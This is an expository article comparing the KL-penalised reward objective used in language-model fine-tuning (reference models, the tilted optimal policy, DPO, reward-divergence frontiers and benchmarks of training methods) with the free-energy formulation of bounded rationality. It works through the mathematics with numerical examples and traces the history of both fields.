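# The reference model in language-model fine-tuning as the default policy of a bounded decision-maker

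## Two fields that arrived at the same formula

In language-model fine-tuning, a reference model is a frozen copy of a model that serves as the baseline for further training. Developers train a live copy to earn a high score for its responses, minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from that of the frozen copy. They usually measure that movement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. The same formula, a score minus a weighted KL divergence, appears in the theory of bounded rationality, which studies how agents decide when time and computing power are short. There it describes an agent who starts from a default way of acting and is penalized for each departure from it. The two fields have separate histories and vocabularies, and they give different reasons for the penalty.

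### Language models, rewards and policies

Given a text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model also defines a distribution over complete responses. The probability that it gives response y to prompt x is written π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with earning rewards, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated a language model as a policy from the outset by fixing the prompt and letting the model generate the rest.

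In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to a large body of human writing. They often follow this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions. Both stages train the model to imitate, and neither includes a measure of how good an answer is.

Reward-based fine-tuning supplies that measure. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the answer and return 1 or 0. For a summary or a piece of advice there is no such program, so developers build a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four responses to the same prompt, then fitted the network so that its scores predicted the choice. (In early trials they had asked for absolute ratings, but people could not give consistent ones.) The language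 model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Such a score is a proxy reward, a rough stand-in for what people want. Even Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60 percent of the time on the sentiment and summarisation comparisons, where random guessing would give 25 percent.

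### The price of leaving the reference

Write π0 for the reference model and π for the policy in training. For a given prompt x, the KL divergence of π from π0 is

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ],

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how much more likely π makes them than π0 does. It equals zero when the two distributions match and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

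Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, a stock answer and an unusual one. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and after fine-tuning the model gives each 0.5. Then

KL(π ‖ π0) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.368 nats instead, so the order of the arguments matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A policy that always gave the unusual answer would have a divergence of ln 10, or 2.303 nats, from the reference, compared with only 0.105 nats for one that always gave the stock answer. With the trained policy as the first argument, the divergence is large when the policy favours responses that are rare under the reference model, and small when it only drops a few of them. If π0 gave some response a probability of zero, any policy that used that response would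 have an infinite divergence from π0.

The entropy of a distribution, H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) · log π(y|x), measures how spread out it is. An even split between two responses has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 0.9/0.1 split has 0.325, and certainty has zero. The KL divergence equals the average of −log π0(y|x) under π, minus the entropy of π. A policy can therefore lower its divergence by choosing responses that are likely under the reference model, or by keeping its choices varied. When the reference distribution is uniform, only the entropy term can change, so penalising the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

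KL divergence also appears in pretraining, with its arguments in the other order. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states that the average training loss equals the KL divergence from human writing to the model's predictions, plus the entropy of human writing, which the model cannot affect. Pretraining therefore lowers this divergence, and the resulting model, perhaps after some instruction tuning, becomes the π0 of the next stage.

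That next stage maximises the penalised objective:

E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π0).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's own responses. Maximising it alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The second term is a penalty for diverging from the reference model, averaged over the same prompts. The KL coefficient λ sets how much extra reward is needed to justify each nat of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe the coefficient in the same way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The best policy under the objective is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/λ) and renormalised.

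In the two-response example, suppose the unusual answer has a reward of 1 and the stock answer 0. Moving from 0.9/0.1 to an even split raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the penalty for this move is 0.255, which leaves a net value of 0.245, better than the 0.1 from staying put. At λ = 1, the penalty is 0.511, more than the 0.4 gain in expected reward. Always giving the unusual answer is worse than staying put even at λ = 0.5, because the divergence of 2.303 nats gives a penalty of 1.151, more than the whole reward.

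λ converts nats into reward, so its size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model, so their λ is in standard deviations of reward per nat.

In practice, the trainer samples a response from the current policy and takes the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token, rather than summing over all possible responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the policy receives the reward once, at the end of the response, and a penalty at each token.

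### From melodies to human preferences

The formula's history in fine-tuning begins in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. In the mid-2000s Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov studied problems in which a controller incurs a penalty for changing a system's passive dynamics, the way the system moves when nobody steers it. When the penalty is a KL divergence, some otherwise hard problems become linear. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective now common in fine-tuning to this work.

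In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to trained sequence models. They started with a recurrent neural network, an older type of sequence model, trained on data to predict the next note of a melody, but its tunes wandered. The team wrote rules of music theory as a reward, but they did not trust the rules to capture what makes a melody good, and earlier methods let reinforcement learning overwrite what a network had learned. So they kept a fixed copy of the network, called the "prior policy", and trained a second network to satisfy the rules while staying close to the first in KL divergence. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, is the penalised objective divided by the penalty coefficient λ, which they write as c. They also used the method to generate drug-like molecules as strings of text.

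Three years later Ziegler and colleagues, citing that work, replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model fitted to human choices. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for people to prefer the fine-tuned model's output to the original's 86 percent of the time.

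The researchers gave several purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. For the style tasks, it was also part of the task definition. Labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model therefore represented a preference missing from the reward, which is a different role from limiting how much the model may change.

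The recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), spread widely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty, most often against a static instruction-tuned model. Some recent work that trains on answers a program can check, such as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), sets the penalty's coefficient to zero. Despite the recipe's popularity, Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood".

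### From Simon to free energy

Bounded rationality is the older of the two fields. In the 1950s the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon objected to models in which a decision-maker knows every option, foresees every consequence and computes the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts his example of chess, where an exact solution would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon proposed satisficing instead, which means looking through the options until one meets a preset standard and then stopping. Economists soon developed another version, in which the agent still maximises but takes into account the time and effort that deciding takes. Simon was more interested in how decision-makers actually search than in whether their behaviour looks like the solution to such a maximisation problem.

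A theory that subtracts the effort of deciding from the value of the decision needs a common unit for both. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) takes one from physics. Squeezing a gas particle into a smaller part of its box narrows down its position and takes work proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the volume shrinks. By analogy, an agent that narrows its distribution over actions should expend effort in proportion to the information involved. The effort of moving from an "initial default policy" to a new policy is then a KL divergence times a conversion factor. Subtracting it from expected utility, the theory's measure of how desirable outcomes are, gives the penalised objective again.

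In a second paper, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derived the cost from three axioms: the cost of a change depends only on its probability, costs add up over successive steps, and less probable changes cost more. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm of the probability satisfies all three.

By 2015, when *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* by Ortega, Braun and colleagues consolidated the theory, researchers described deliberation as transforming a prior policy into a posterior one and called the objective free energy. Ortega and colleagues list Kappen and Todorov among their forerunners, so the two histories share an ancestor. But they note that randomness in behaviour comes from the environment's passive dynamics in KL control, whereas in their theory it comes from the agent's limited capacity to process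 information.

### A dictionary and its limits

The correspondence between the fields runs term by term.

| Symbol | Fine-tuning | Bounded decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| x | prompt | situation |
| y | response | action |
| π0 | reference model | default policy, or prior policy |
| π | fine-tuned policy | deliberated policy, or posterior policy |
| r | reward | utility |
| λ | KL coefficient | inverse of the degree of rationality |
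| E[r] − λ · KL | KL-penalised reward | free energy |

Papers use different symbols for the weight on the divergence. In what follows, that weight is always λ, and a high λ penalizes departures from the default heavily. Fine-tuning papers usually call it β, so a large β holds the model near its reference. Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper puts 1/β in front of the divergence, so a large β there describes an agent that moves far from its default. Their 2011 paper uses α for the weight itself, while Ortega and colleagues use α for its inverse in 2015.

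The extreme values of λ give some reason to doubt that the formula means the same thing in both fields. As λ falls to zero, the agent of Ortega and colleagues becomes perfectly rational and takes the action with the highest utility. As λ grows without limit, the agent has no resources and acts on its prior. The penalty in this theory reflects a limit on the agent's resources for processing information, and the agent would be better off without that limit. In fine-tuning with a learned reward, however, a λ of zero is dangerous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the exploitation of reward-model errors as the reason for having a penalty, and that reason would still apply to a developer with unlimited computing power.

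The origin of π0 is another source of doubt. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon observed that the character of a rational-choice model depends mainly on what it treats as given, the constraints that are "not themselves the objects of rational calculation". A reference model is usually given, since a developer picks a checkpoint and freezes it before the run begins, but a default policy need not be. In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019), which cites bounded rationality as a motivation, the default policy learns alongside the agent's own policy and comes to hold behaviour that is useful in many contexts. The algebra is identical for a single prompt with π0 already in place, but it differs across many prompts because a default that is free to move will settle where the average penalty for departing from it is lowest.

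## The optimal policy and what a KL budget can buy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective has an exact solution that takes a few lines of algebra. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, define

Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over responses from the reference model, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution, π*, is the tilted policy. It is the reference model with more weight on high-reward responses and less on the others. Taking the logarithm of π* and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the two policies:

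r(y) = λ · log [ π*(y) / π0(y) ] + λ · log Z.

Now substitute this expression for the reward in the penalised objective of any policy π. The terms in π0 cancel, which leaves

E[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π0) = λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

On the right-hand side, π appears only in the divergence from π*, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The objective therefore has a maximum of λ log Z, and π* is the only policy that reaches it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists the conditions for this argument: the policies give positive probability to the same responses as the reference model, and Z, the expected rewards and the divergences are finite. A finite vocabulary, a length limit and a bounded reward are enough to make those quantities finite.

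The identity holds for every policy, so it also measures how far a policy is from the best one. The shortfall is λ times the policy's KL divergence from π*. Training on the penalised reward thus moves a model towards π* in KL divergence, although nobody has a copy of π* to aim at. (Korbak and colleagues read π* as a Bayesian posterior.)

In bounded rationality, λ log Z is the highest free energy that the agent can reach. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) calls it a soft value because it lies between the mean reward under the reference model and the highest reward available. It approaches the mean as λ grows and the maximum as λ shrinks.

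### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, for a mean reward of 0.35. At λ = 1, the exponential weights are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, which add up to Z = 1.749. Dividing by Z gives a tilted policy of about (0.400, 0.389, 0.211), with a mean reward of 0.811 and a divergence of 0.252 nats from the reference. The net value is 0.811 − 0.252 = 0.559, which equals log Z.

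| λ | Tilted policy | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) | λ log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.700, 0.250, 0.050) | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 |
| 2 | (0.561, 0.330, 0.109) | 0.548 | 0.052 | 0.443 |
| 1 | (0.400, 0.389, 0.211) | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 |
| 0.5 | (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 1.385 | 1.106 | 0.832 |
| 0.1 | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) | 2.000 | 2.993 | 1.700 |

A policy that gives each response a probability of one third has a mean reward of 1, which is more than the tilted policy gets at λ = 1. But its divergence from the reference is 0.481 nats, so its net value is 0.519. This is 0.040 less than the net value of π*, and the difference equals the policy's divergence from π*, as the identity implies.

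The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For two responses a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = [ π0(a)/π0(b) ] · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/λ ).

At λ = 1, the reward gap of 2 between the best and worst responses multiplies the odds of the best over the worst by 7.389, from 0.071 to 0.528. This factor depends on the rewards only through their gap, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged.

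At very large λ the odds between responses stay as they were in the reference model, and at very small λ all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, point out that responses tied for the top score keep their relative weights from the reference model. If the reference model solves a mathematics problem a quarter of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then in the limit of small λ the tilted policy gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as before, at a divergence of log 4, or 1.386 nats. Narrowing the policy to fewer of the correct answers would increase the divergence without increasing the reward.

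A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. A language model usually gives at least a tiny probability to any string of tokens, so in practice an unlikely response is still possible under π* but needs a larger reward to become likely. Suppose that a response has probability p under the reference model and all the others share a lower reward. To reach a probability of one half under π*, it needs a reward advantage of λ · log((1 − p)/p). For p = 0.01 that is 4.6λ, and for p = 10⁻³⁰ it is about 69λ. A low reward makes a response rarer under π* but never removes it, as long as the reward is finite and the reference model might give that response.

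### Penalties and budgets

A developer could limit divergence instead of penalising it, and maximise expected reward among policies with KL(π ‖ π0) ≤ ε. The two problems have the same solutions. Let π* be the tilted policy for some λ, and let ε be its divergence from the reference. Another policy with at least as much expected reward and no more divergence would have at least as high a penalised value, which is impossible because π* is the unique maximiser. So π* has the highest expected reward possible within the budget ε. Conversely, lowering λ raises the divergence of π* continuously, so every budget has a matching λ until the budget is large enough for the policy to give only top-scoring responses. In the three-response example, that happens at log 20, or 2.996 nats, and a larger budget doesn't increase expected reward.

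Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this equivalence to extend the analysis beyond penalised training. Varying λ traces a frontier of the highest mean reward possible at each divergence. This frontier applies to any method of producing responses, including methods with no KL penalty.

The slope of the frontier at each point is λ, so λ is the rate at which a little more divergence adds reward there, not the average reward per nat up to that point. In the example, the first 0.252 nats raise the mean reward by 0.461, or 1.83 per nat. Going from there to the policy for λ = 0.5 takes another 0.854 nats and adds 0.574, or 0.67 per nat. The rate falls because the changes that add the most reward per nat come first.

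Fine-tuning uses the same λ for many prompts, which corresponds to a budget for their average divergence from the reference model. The optimal policy π* divides this budget unevenly. If all responses to a prompt have the same reward, π* equals the reference model on that prompt and uses none of the budget. It uses more than the average amount on prompts where the reward varies widely among plausible responses.

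### One token at a time

The tilted policy is a distribution over whole responses, whereas a language model produces one token after another. To get from one to the other, let a prefix s be the prompt together with the tokens so far, and define its soft value as

V(s) = λ · log of the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's completions of s.

The soft value of a finished response is its reward, and the soft value of the bare prompt is λ log Z. In between, each value follows from the values one token later:

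V(s) = λ · log Σ π0(a|s) · exp( V(sa)/λ ),

where a runs over the possible next tokens and sa is the prefix with a added. This is a soft version of the Bellman equation, the rule in reinforcement learning that computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The standard rule takes the best next value. As *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains, the soft rule replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and recovers the maximum as λ approaches zero.

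The best probability for each token is then

π*(a|s) = π0(a|s) · exp( (V(sa) − V(s))/λ ).

Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) prove in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that these token probabilities reproduce the tilted policy. When we multiply them along a response, each intermediate soft value appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final reward and the initial soft value remain there. The product is π0(y) · exp((r(y) − λ log Z)/λ), which is π*(y).

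In the three-response example, suppose that the worst response begins with token A and the other two with token B. The reference model starts with B 30 percent of the time, and after B it gives the two better responses probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6. At λ = 1, the soft value after A is 0 and the soft value after B is 1.252. The latter is higher than the mean reward after B, 1.167, because the soft value gives extra weight to the chance of the best response. The formula raises the probability of B from 0.300 to 0.600. After B, the two responses have probabilities of 0.648 and 0.352, and multiplying by 0.600 recovers their overall probabilities, 0.389 and 0.211.

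*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the shortcut of tilting each token by the mean reward that follows it generally leads to a different target from the tilted distribution over whole responses. In the example, the shortcut gives B a probability of 0.579 instead of 0.600. The mean reward is the average when the reference model writes the rest of the response, whereas the soft value also includes the effect of the optimal policy tilting later tokens.

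*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortfall formula also holds at the token level: a policy's shortfall is λ times its KL divergence from π* at each token, added up over the prefixes the policy itself produces. A large error after a prefix the policy almost never produces therefore lowers the objective only slightly.

### Reading a reward off two policies

The equation that expresses the reward through π* and π0 is also the basis of a training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response y1 to response y2 is

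σ( r(y1) − r(y2) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Substituting the expression for the reward gives

r(y1) − r(y2) = λ · log [ π*(y1)/π0(y1) ] − λ · log [ π*(y2)/π0(y2) ].

The term λ log Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This avoids computing Z, which would require a sum over every possible response. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained and adjusts that policy until the reward differences fit the human choices. The derivation assumes nothing about where the reward comes from, so, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) observes, it applies even to the true reward behind people's preferences and the best policy for that reward.

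The quantity λ · log[π(y)/π0(y)] is called the implicit reward. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the implicit rewards of the tilted policy are −0.559, 0.441 and 1.441. Adding log Z, which is 0.559, recovers the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without Z, the two policies determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so we can tell which responses are better and by how much, but not whether a prompt's responses are good overall. The size of the gaps also depends on the value assumed for λ. Someone who took λ to be 2 would find gaps twice as large, because the tilted policy depends on the reward and λ only through their ratio.

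Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the inversion to single tokens. A token's implicit reward is the change in soft value it causes, plus any reward the token itself earns. Token rewards are even less determined than rewards for whole responses, because one can shift reward from a later token to an earlier one without changing the optimal policy. For the same reason, *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) warns that a score for the finished response does not determine how much credit each token deserves.

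The inversion works for any policy, including a bad one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, as long as it gives no responses that the reference model rules out. This weakens one argument for the decision-theoretic reading. One can always describe a fine-tuned model as an agent that trades some reward optimally against divergence from its default, because some reward can be constructed to make the description true. The description is informative about the model only if the reward comes from elsewhere, such as a reward model that existed before training, and the policy matches the optimum for that reward.

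A real network may be unable to represent the tilted policy for a given reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that rewards and policies correspond exactly only if the policy can set the probability of every response independently. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of the rewards one could define.

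### The exact reward gain

Researchers first observed that the gain in reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A later proof established a square-root upper bound on this gain for a broad class of rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues then replaced the bound with an equality for the maximum gain at a given divergence.

Their proof takes two averages of the equation r = λ log(π*/π0) + λ log Z. Averaging over responses from π* gives

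mean reward under π* = λ · KL(π* ‖ π0) + λ · log Z.

Averaging over responses from π0 gives

mean reward under π0 = −λ · KL(π0 ‖ π*) + λ · log Z.

Subtracting one from the other removes Z:

reward gain = λ · [ KL(π* ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π*) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.252 and 0.209 nats. They add up to 0.461, which matches the rise in mean reward from 0.350 to 0.811. At λ = 0.5 they are 1.106 and 0.963 nats, and half their sum is 1.035, which again equals the rise in mean reward.

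The optimal policy π* incurs a penalty of λ · KL(π* ‖ π0) and improves the penalised objective by λ · KL(π0 ‖ π*) over the reference policy π0. At λ = 1, reward rises by 0.461 and the penalty is 0.252, so the net improvement is 0.209.

Since the formula contains π*, it seems to require the optimal policy before one can compute anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the gain. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z, the factor by which tilting multiplies the probability of y. The mean reward under π* is the average of r · w under the reference model, and w itself has an average of 1 there. Hence

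reward gain = E0[r · w] − E0[r] · E0[w] = Cov0(r, w),

where the subscript 0 marks averages over the reference model's responses. In the example, the factors at λ = 1 are 0.572, 1.554 and 4.225, and their covariance with the rewards is 0.461. The covariance form involves only responses from π0 and their scores. It also works when one tilts by one reward and measures the gain with another, and the same paper uses this to study proxy rewards.

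The square-root law follows if the rewards of the reference model's responses have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r/λ) shifts its mean by σ²/λ and leaves its width unchanged. The shift is the reward gain. Both KL divergences equal σ²/(2λ²), so the formula for the gain gives σ²/λ again, and eliminating λ yields

reward gain = σ · √( 2 · KL(π* ‖ π0) ).

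A gain of one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats of KL divergence, a gain of two takes 2 nats, and a gain of three takes 4.5 nats. Doubling the gain quadruples the divergence required.

For other reward distributions, the law is accurate only when the divergence is small. The rewards in the three-response example have a standard deviation of 0.572. At a divergence of 0.052 nats, the law predicts a gain of 0.185, while the true gain is 0.198. At 1.106 nats, it predicts 0.851, while the true gain is 1.035. The predictions are too low because the rare high reward makes tilting more productive than in the Gaussian case. If the reward has a maximum, the law must eventually overestimate the gain, because its prediction grows without limit as the divergence increases.

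### Estimating the frontier

One can estimate the frontier for a real language model by sampling n responses to a prompt from the reference model and giving each a score r. Each response gets a weight proportional to exp(r/λ), and the weights sum to one. The weighted mean of the scores minus their plain mean estimates the reward gain. The weighted mean divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the plain mean of exp(r/λ), estimates the divergence. Repeating the calculation on the same samples for many values of λ traces the curve before any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same reweighting, with 8,192 samples per prompt, as an idealised stand-in for KL-penalised training.

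Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In their experiments, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, but small values of λ needed more, because a few high-scoring responses then receive most of the weight. With only 10 or 100 samples, the estimated frontier was too low and ended too early.

The method cannot estimate a divergence above log n, which it reaches when one of the n samples has all the weight. For 10,000 samples, that limit is 9.21 nats. A response that the reference model gives once in a million attempts will probably be missing from the samples, so the estimate leaves out whatever reward a policy could gain by making that response common.

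### How close training methods come

Once they had the frontier, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested four ways of raising the reward: best-of-N, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and DPO. Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score, without any training. PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update and uses a second network to predict rewards. GRPO omits that network and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

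The researchers ran tests on two tasks, safety and summarisation. For safety, they used BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The reference was a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, and they trained the reward model on human safety preferences. For summarisation, they used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the reference and another Pythia model as the reward model. They estimated the frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt, varied N from 1 to 10,000, and tried 13 to 18 combinations of settings for each training method on each task.

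The table gives each method's largest reward gain within the range of divergences covered by the estimated frontier, which ended at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summarisation. Gains are in the units of each task's own reward model, so the two tasks can be compared only as percentages.

| Method | Safety: gain | Share of limit | Summaries: gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
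| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

Best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier at every divergence, although earlier proofs had shown that it cannot be exactly optimal for finite N. In the three-response example, for instance, picking the better of two samples gives a mean reward of 0.608 at 0.097 nats, while the tilted policy with the same divergence gets 0.625. The close agreement at the far end of the curve is partly built in, because the estimated limit there is nearly the best score among 10,000 samples, which is what best-of-N returns when N = 10,000. The agreement at lower divergences is more informative.

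The three training methods fell well below the frontier at every divergence tested. The percentages do not measure the gap at equal divergence, because a method's best run may have ended well short of the point where the frontier is highest. DPO was also at a disadvantage that has little to do with optimisation, since it learned from preference data without access to the reward model that scored it. For summarisation, the researchers left PPO's two best runs out of their main comparison because the results were so noisy. Whether PPO or GRPO ranks higher depends on the measure. GRPO reached the higher maximum on both tasks, but when the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, PPO had the larger area under its curve on both.

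Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't establish the cause of the gap, but they suggest that training may use too few responses per prompt or that the reward scores may be poorly calibrated. Both reference models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the gap may differ in size for newer ones. Best-of-N is not a practical replacement for training at the high end of the KL range, where it needs nearly 10,000 responses and as many reward calculations for each prompt. The KL divergence does not measure this computation.

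### A trained model is not the tilted policy

The benchmark gives a reason to distinguish π* from a trained model. The formula for π* describes the target of training, so its consequences hold for a trained model only as far as training has reached that target. One consequence is that λ, the reward and the reference model together determine the policy. In the researchers' trial runs, however, the results also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and does not appear in the formula. In the DPO runs on the safety task with λ = 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the largest gain was 1.690 at the lowest learning rate and 0.516 at a rate ten times higher.

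A lower λ should also give a higher reward, but the opposite happened in the GRPO runs on summaries. With the same learning rate, batch size and number of responses per prompt, the largest gain within the measured range was 0.225 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.282 at λ = 0.07.

The mismatch is greatest when λ is tiny compared with the reward, as it often is in training on problems with checkable answers. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems with the reward gap between right and wrong answers set to 200, 2,000 or 5,000 times λ. Even a ratio of 200 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more than 10⁸⁶. If the reference model solved a problem once in a million attempts, the tilted policy would solve it practically every time. The formula therefore predicts almost the same policy in all three cases. But in the experiment, higher ratios made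 progress level off much earlier, and lower ratios led to a lower final accuracy. λ affected the course of training, which the formula for the optimum does not describe. Jia and colleagues add that common algorithms rescale the rewards and clip large updates, so their updates need not lead to the tilted policy.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm built on soft values and finds nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence on TL;DR and on a dataset of assistant dialogues. This agreement is not evidence that the algorithms have reached the optimum, because both could share a shortfall like the one that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured for PPO.

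If the network cannot represent π*, the outcome depends on the training method, even when each method's objective is optimised perfectly. Maximising the penalised reward finds the available policy with the smallest KL divergence from π*. Some methods instead fit the equation for the reward directly by minimising the squared error in the log-ratios, which Zhang shows can select a different policy.

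By the same equation, r(y) − λ · log[π(y)/π0(y)] equals λ log Z for every response to a prompt under the tilted policy. A developer can therefore test a model by computing this quantity for several responses to the same prompt. If the values differ, the model has not reached the optimum. In the three-response example at λ = 1, the quantity is 0.559 for every response under the tilted policy. Under the policy that gives each response a probability of one third, the values are 0.742, 0.712 and 0.103. The last value is low because this policy gives the response that is rarest under the reference model more probability than its reward justifies.

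## Is the KL penalty a cost of thinking?

If λ · KL is a cost of thinking, it should increase with the amount of some resource that an agent uses to decide, such as time, energy or the number of options it examines. Ortega and colleagues give the most complete argument that it does.

They first reject a simpler approach, in which the agent subtracts the cost of evaluating each option from its utility and maximises the difference. That difference is itself a utility function, and maximising it also takes deliberation. Subtracting the cost of that deliberation creates another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Their agent therefore does not reason about its own costs. It tries to maximise utility, runs out of resources at a point it cannot predict, and acts on what it has found so far. To an outside observer, it seems to have deliberately traded utility against a cost.

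### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and colleagues find the form of this cost by modeling deliberation as a blind search. An agent draws points at random from a reference set until one lands in a smaller target set. If the target makes up a fraction p of the reference set, the search takes 1/p draws on average. Under the same axioms as in Ortega and Braun's 2012 paper, the cost is again a multiple of −log p, which is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Because costs add up over stages, narrowing the set to a quarter in one step costs the same as halving it twice.

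The KL divergence appears when the agent chooses among several options. Each option corresponds to a region of the reference set, with a size equal to the option's probability under the default policy. The target covers part of each region, with a larger share for better options. A draw that lands in the target selects the option whose region it is in. Then −log p equals the average difficulty of hitting the target within the selected option's region, plus the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the default. Ortega and colleagues define an option's utility as the negative of the difficulty within its region, up to a constant, and the free energy follows from this sum.

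In this derivation, utility is a kind of search difficulty. In fine-tuning, however, the reward comes from a reward model or a program that checks answers, and it need not depend on how hard a response is to find. The KL divergence is also only one of two parts of the search cost in the derivation.

The requirement that costs add up singles out KL. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, start from a weaker requirement, counting as a cost any function that increases whenever a decision-maker becomes less uncertain relative to its prior. Many measures qualify, including the f-divergences, a large family that contains KL. They prove that splitting a decision into stages never raises the total cost under an f-divergence, and that the total always stays the same only for KL and its multiples.

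Suppose an agent narrows eight equally likely options to one. The KL divergence is 3 bits whether the agent does this in one step or halves the options three times, at 1 bit each. The Pearson χ² divergence, another member of the family, is 7 for the single step but totals 3 for the three halvings, at 1 each. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL might therefore represent the minimum processing cost, which no better procedure can reduce.

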